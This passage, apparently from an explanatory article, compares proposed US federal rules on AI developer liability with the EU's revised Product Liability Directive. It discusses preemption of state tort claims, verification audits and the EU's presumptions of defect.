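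That last recommendation could greatly limit liability if "penalise" covers damages as well as fines. Victims of a terrorist who misused a model could then no longer sue its developer for damages. Developers would get the protection that Ball proposed without having to join a certification system, and perhaps without his exceptions for reckless or grossly negligent companies. The recommendation would probably not cover the escaped worm, because no third party misused the model.

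In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. According to the Assembly committee's summary, a federal centre would license verification organisations. Large frontier developers would have to hire one twice a year and give it unredacted documents. The organisation would check whether the developer had complied with the Act and whether its safety framework and safeguards were adequate.

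Judging adequacy goes further than the Illinois audit, which mainly checks compliance, but it still isn't approval in the sense that mattered in *Riegel*. The centre could refer a problem to the attorney general, but the committee's summary mentions no power to stop a release. If Congress attached a ban on state "requirements" to such a system, developers could gain the protection that makers of approved medical devices have, without needing approval themselves.

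The draft would displace state law for three years, according to GovTech. If that included tort claims, people hurt in the second year might never recover anything unless Congress preserved their right to sue later.

A federal right to sue, like the one in the AI LEAD Act, would give victims in every state a similar claim. Companies that complain about differing state laws would get more consistency from such a bill than from one that only abolished claims, and victims would keep a remedy.

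By early October 2026 Congress had enacted none of these proposals. Supporters will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Until Congress acts, state courts will decide what a careless developer owes, and the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois will govern what developers must publish and who must audit them.

### The European rule

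The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive takes a stricter approach to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. If a defective product injures someone, damages private property or destroys personal data, the manufacturer is liable without proof of carelessness.

If a manufacturer broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, the court presumes that the product was defective. A manufacturer that followed the rules can still be liable. Compliance is a defense only if the law itself caused the defect, for example by requiring the dangerous feature.

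The directive also makes claims easier to prove. Once victims present a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and it presumes a defect if the manufacturer refuses. If a product's complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that victims have shown to be likely. These rules would help victims prove claims involving opaque AI models, which American victims may have to investigate at great expense.

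The old European directive allowed countries to cap a manufacturer's total liability for identical products with the same defect. Germany set its cap at €85 million. The new directive removes that option, while some Americans are proposing new liability caps.

The European directive also has limits. Only individuals can claim compensation under it, so if a model destroyed the computers of a hospital or power company, that organization would have to use other law. Manufacturers can usually defend themselves by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time, which might excuse a developer whose model did something truly unexpected. The directive doesn't cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

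It applies only to products that a company has put on the market or into service. A worm that escaped from a laboratory during testing would probably not be covered, so victims would have to prove fault under national law. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make such claims easier to prove but withdrew it in 2025.
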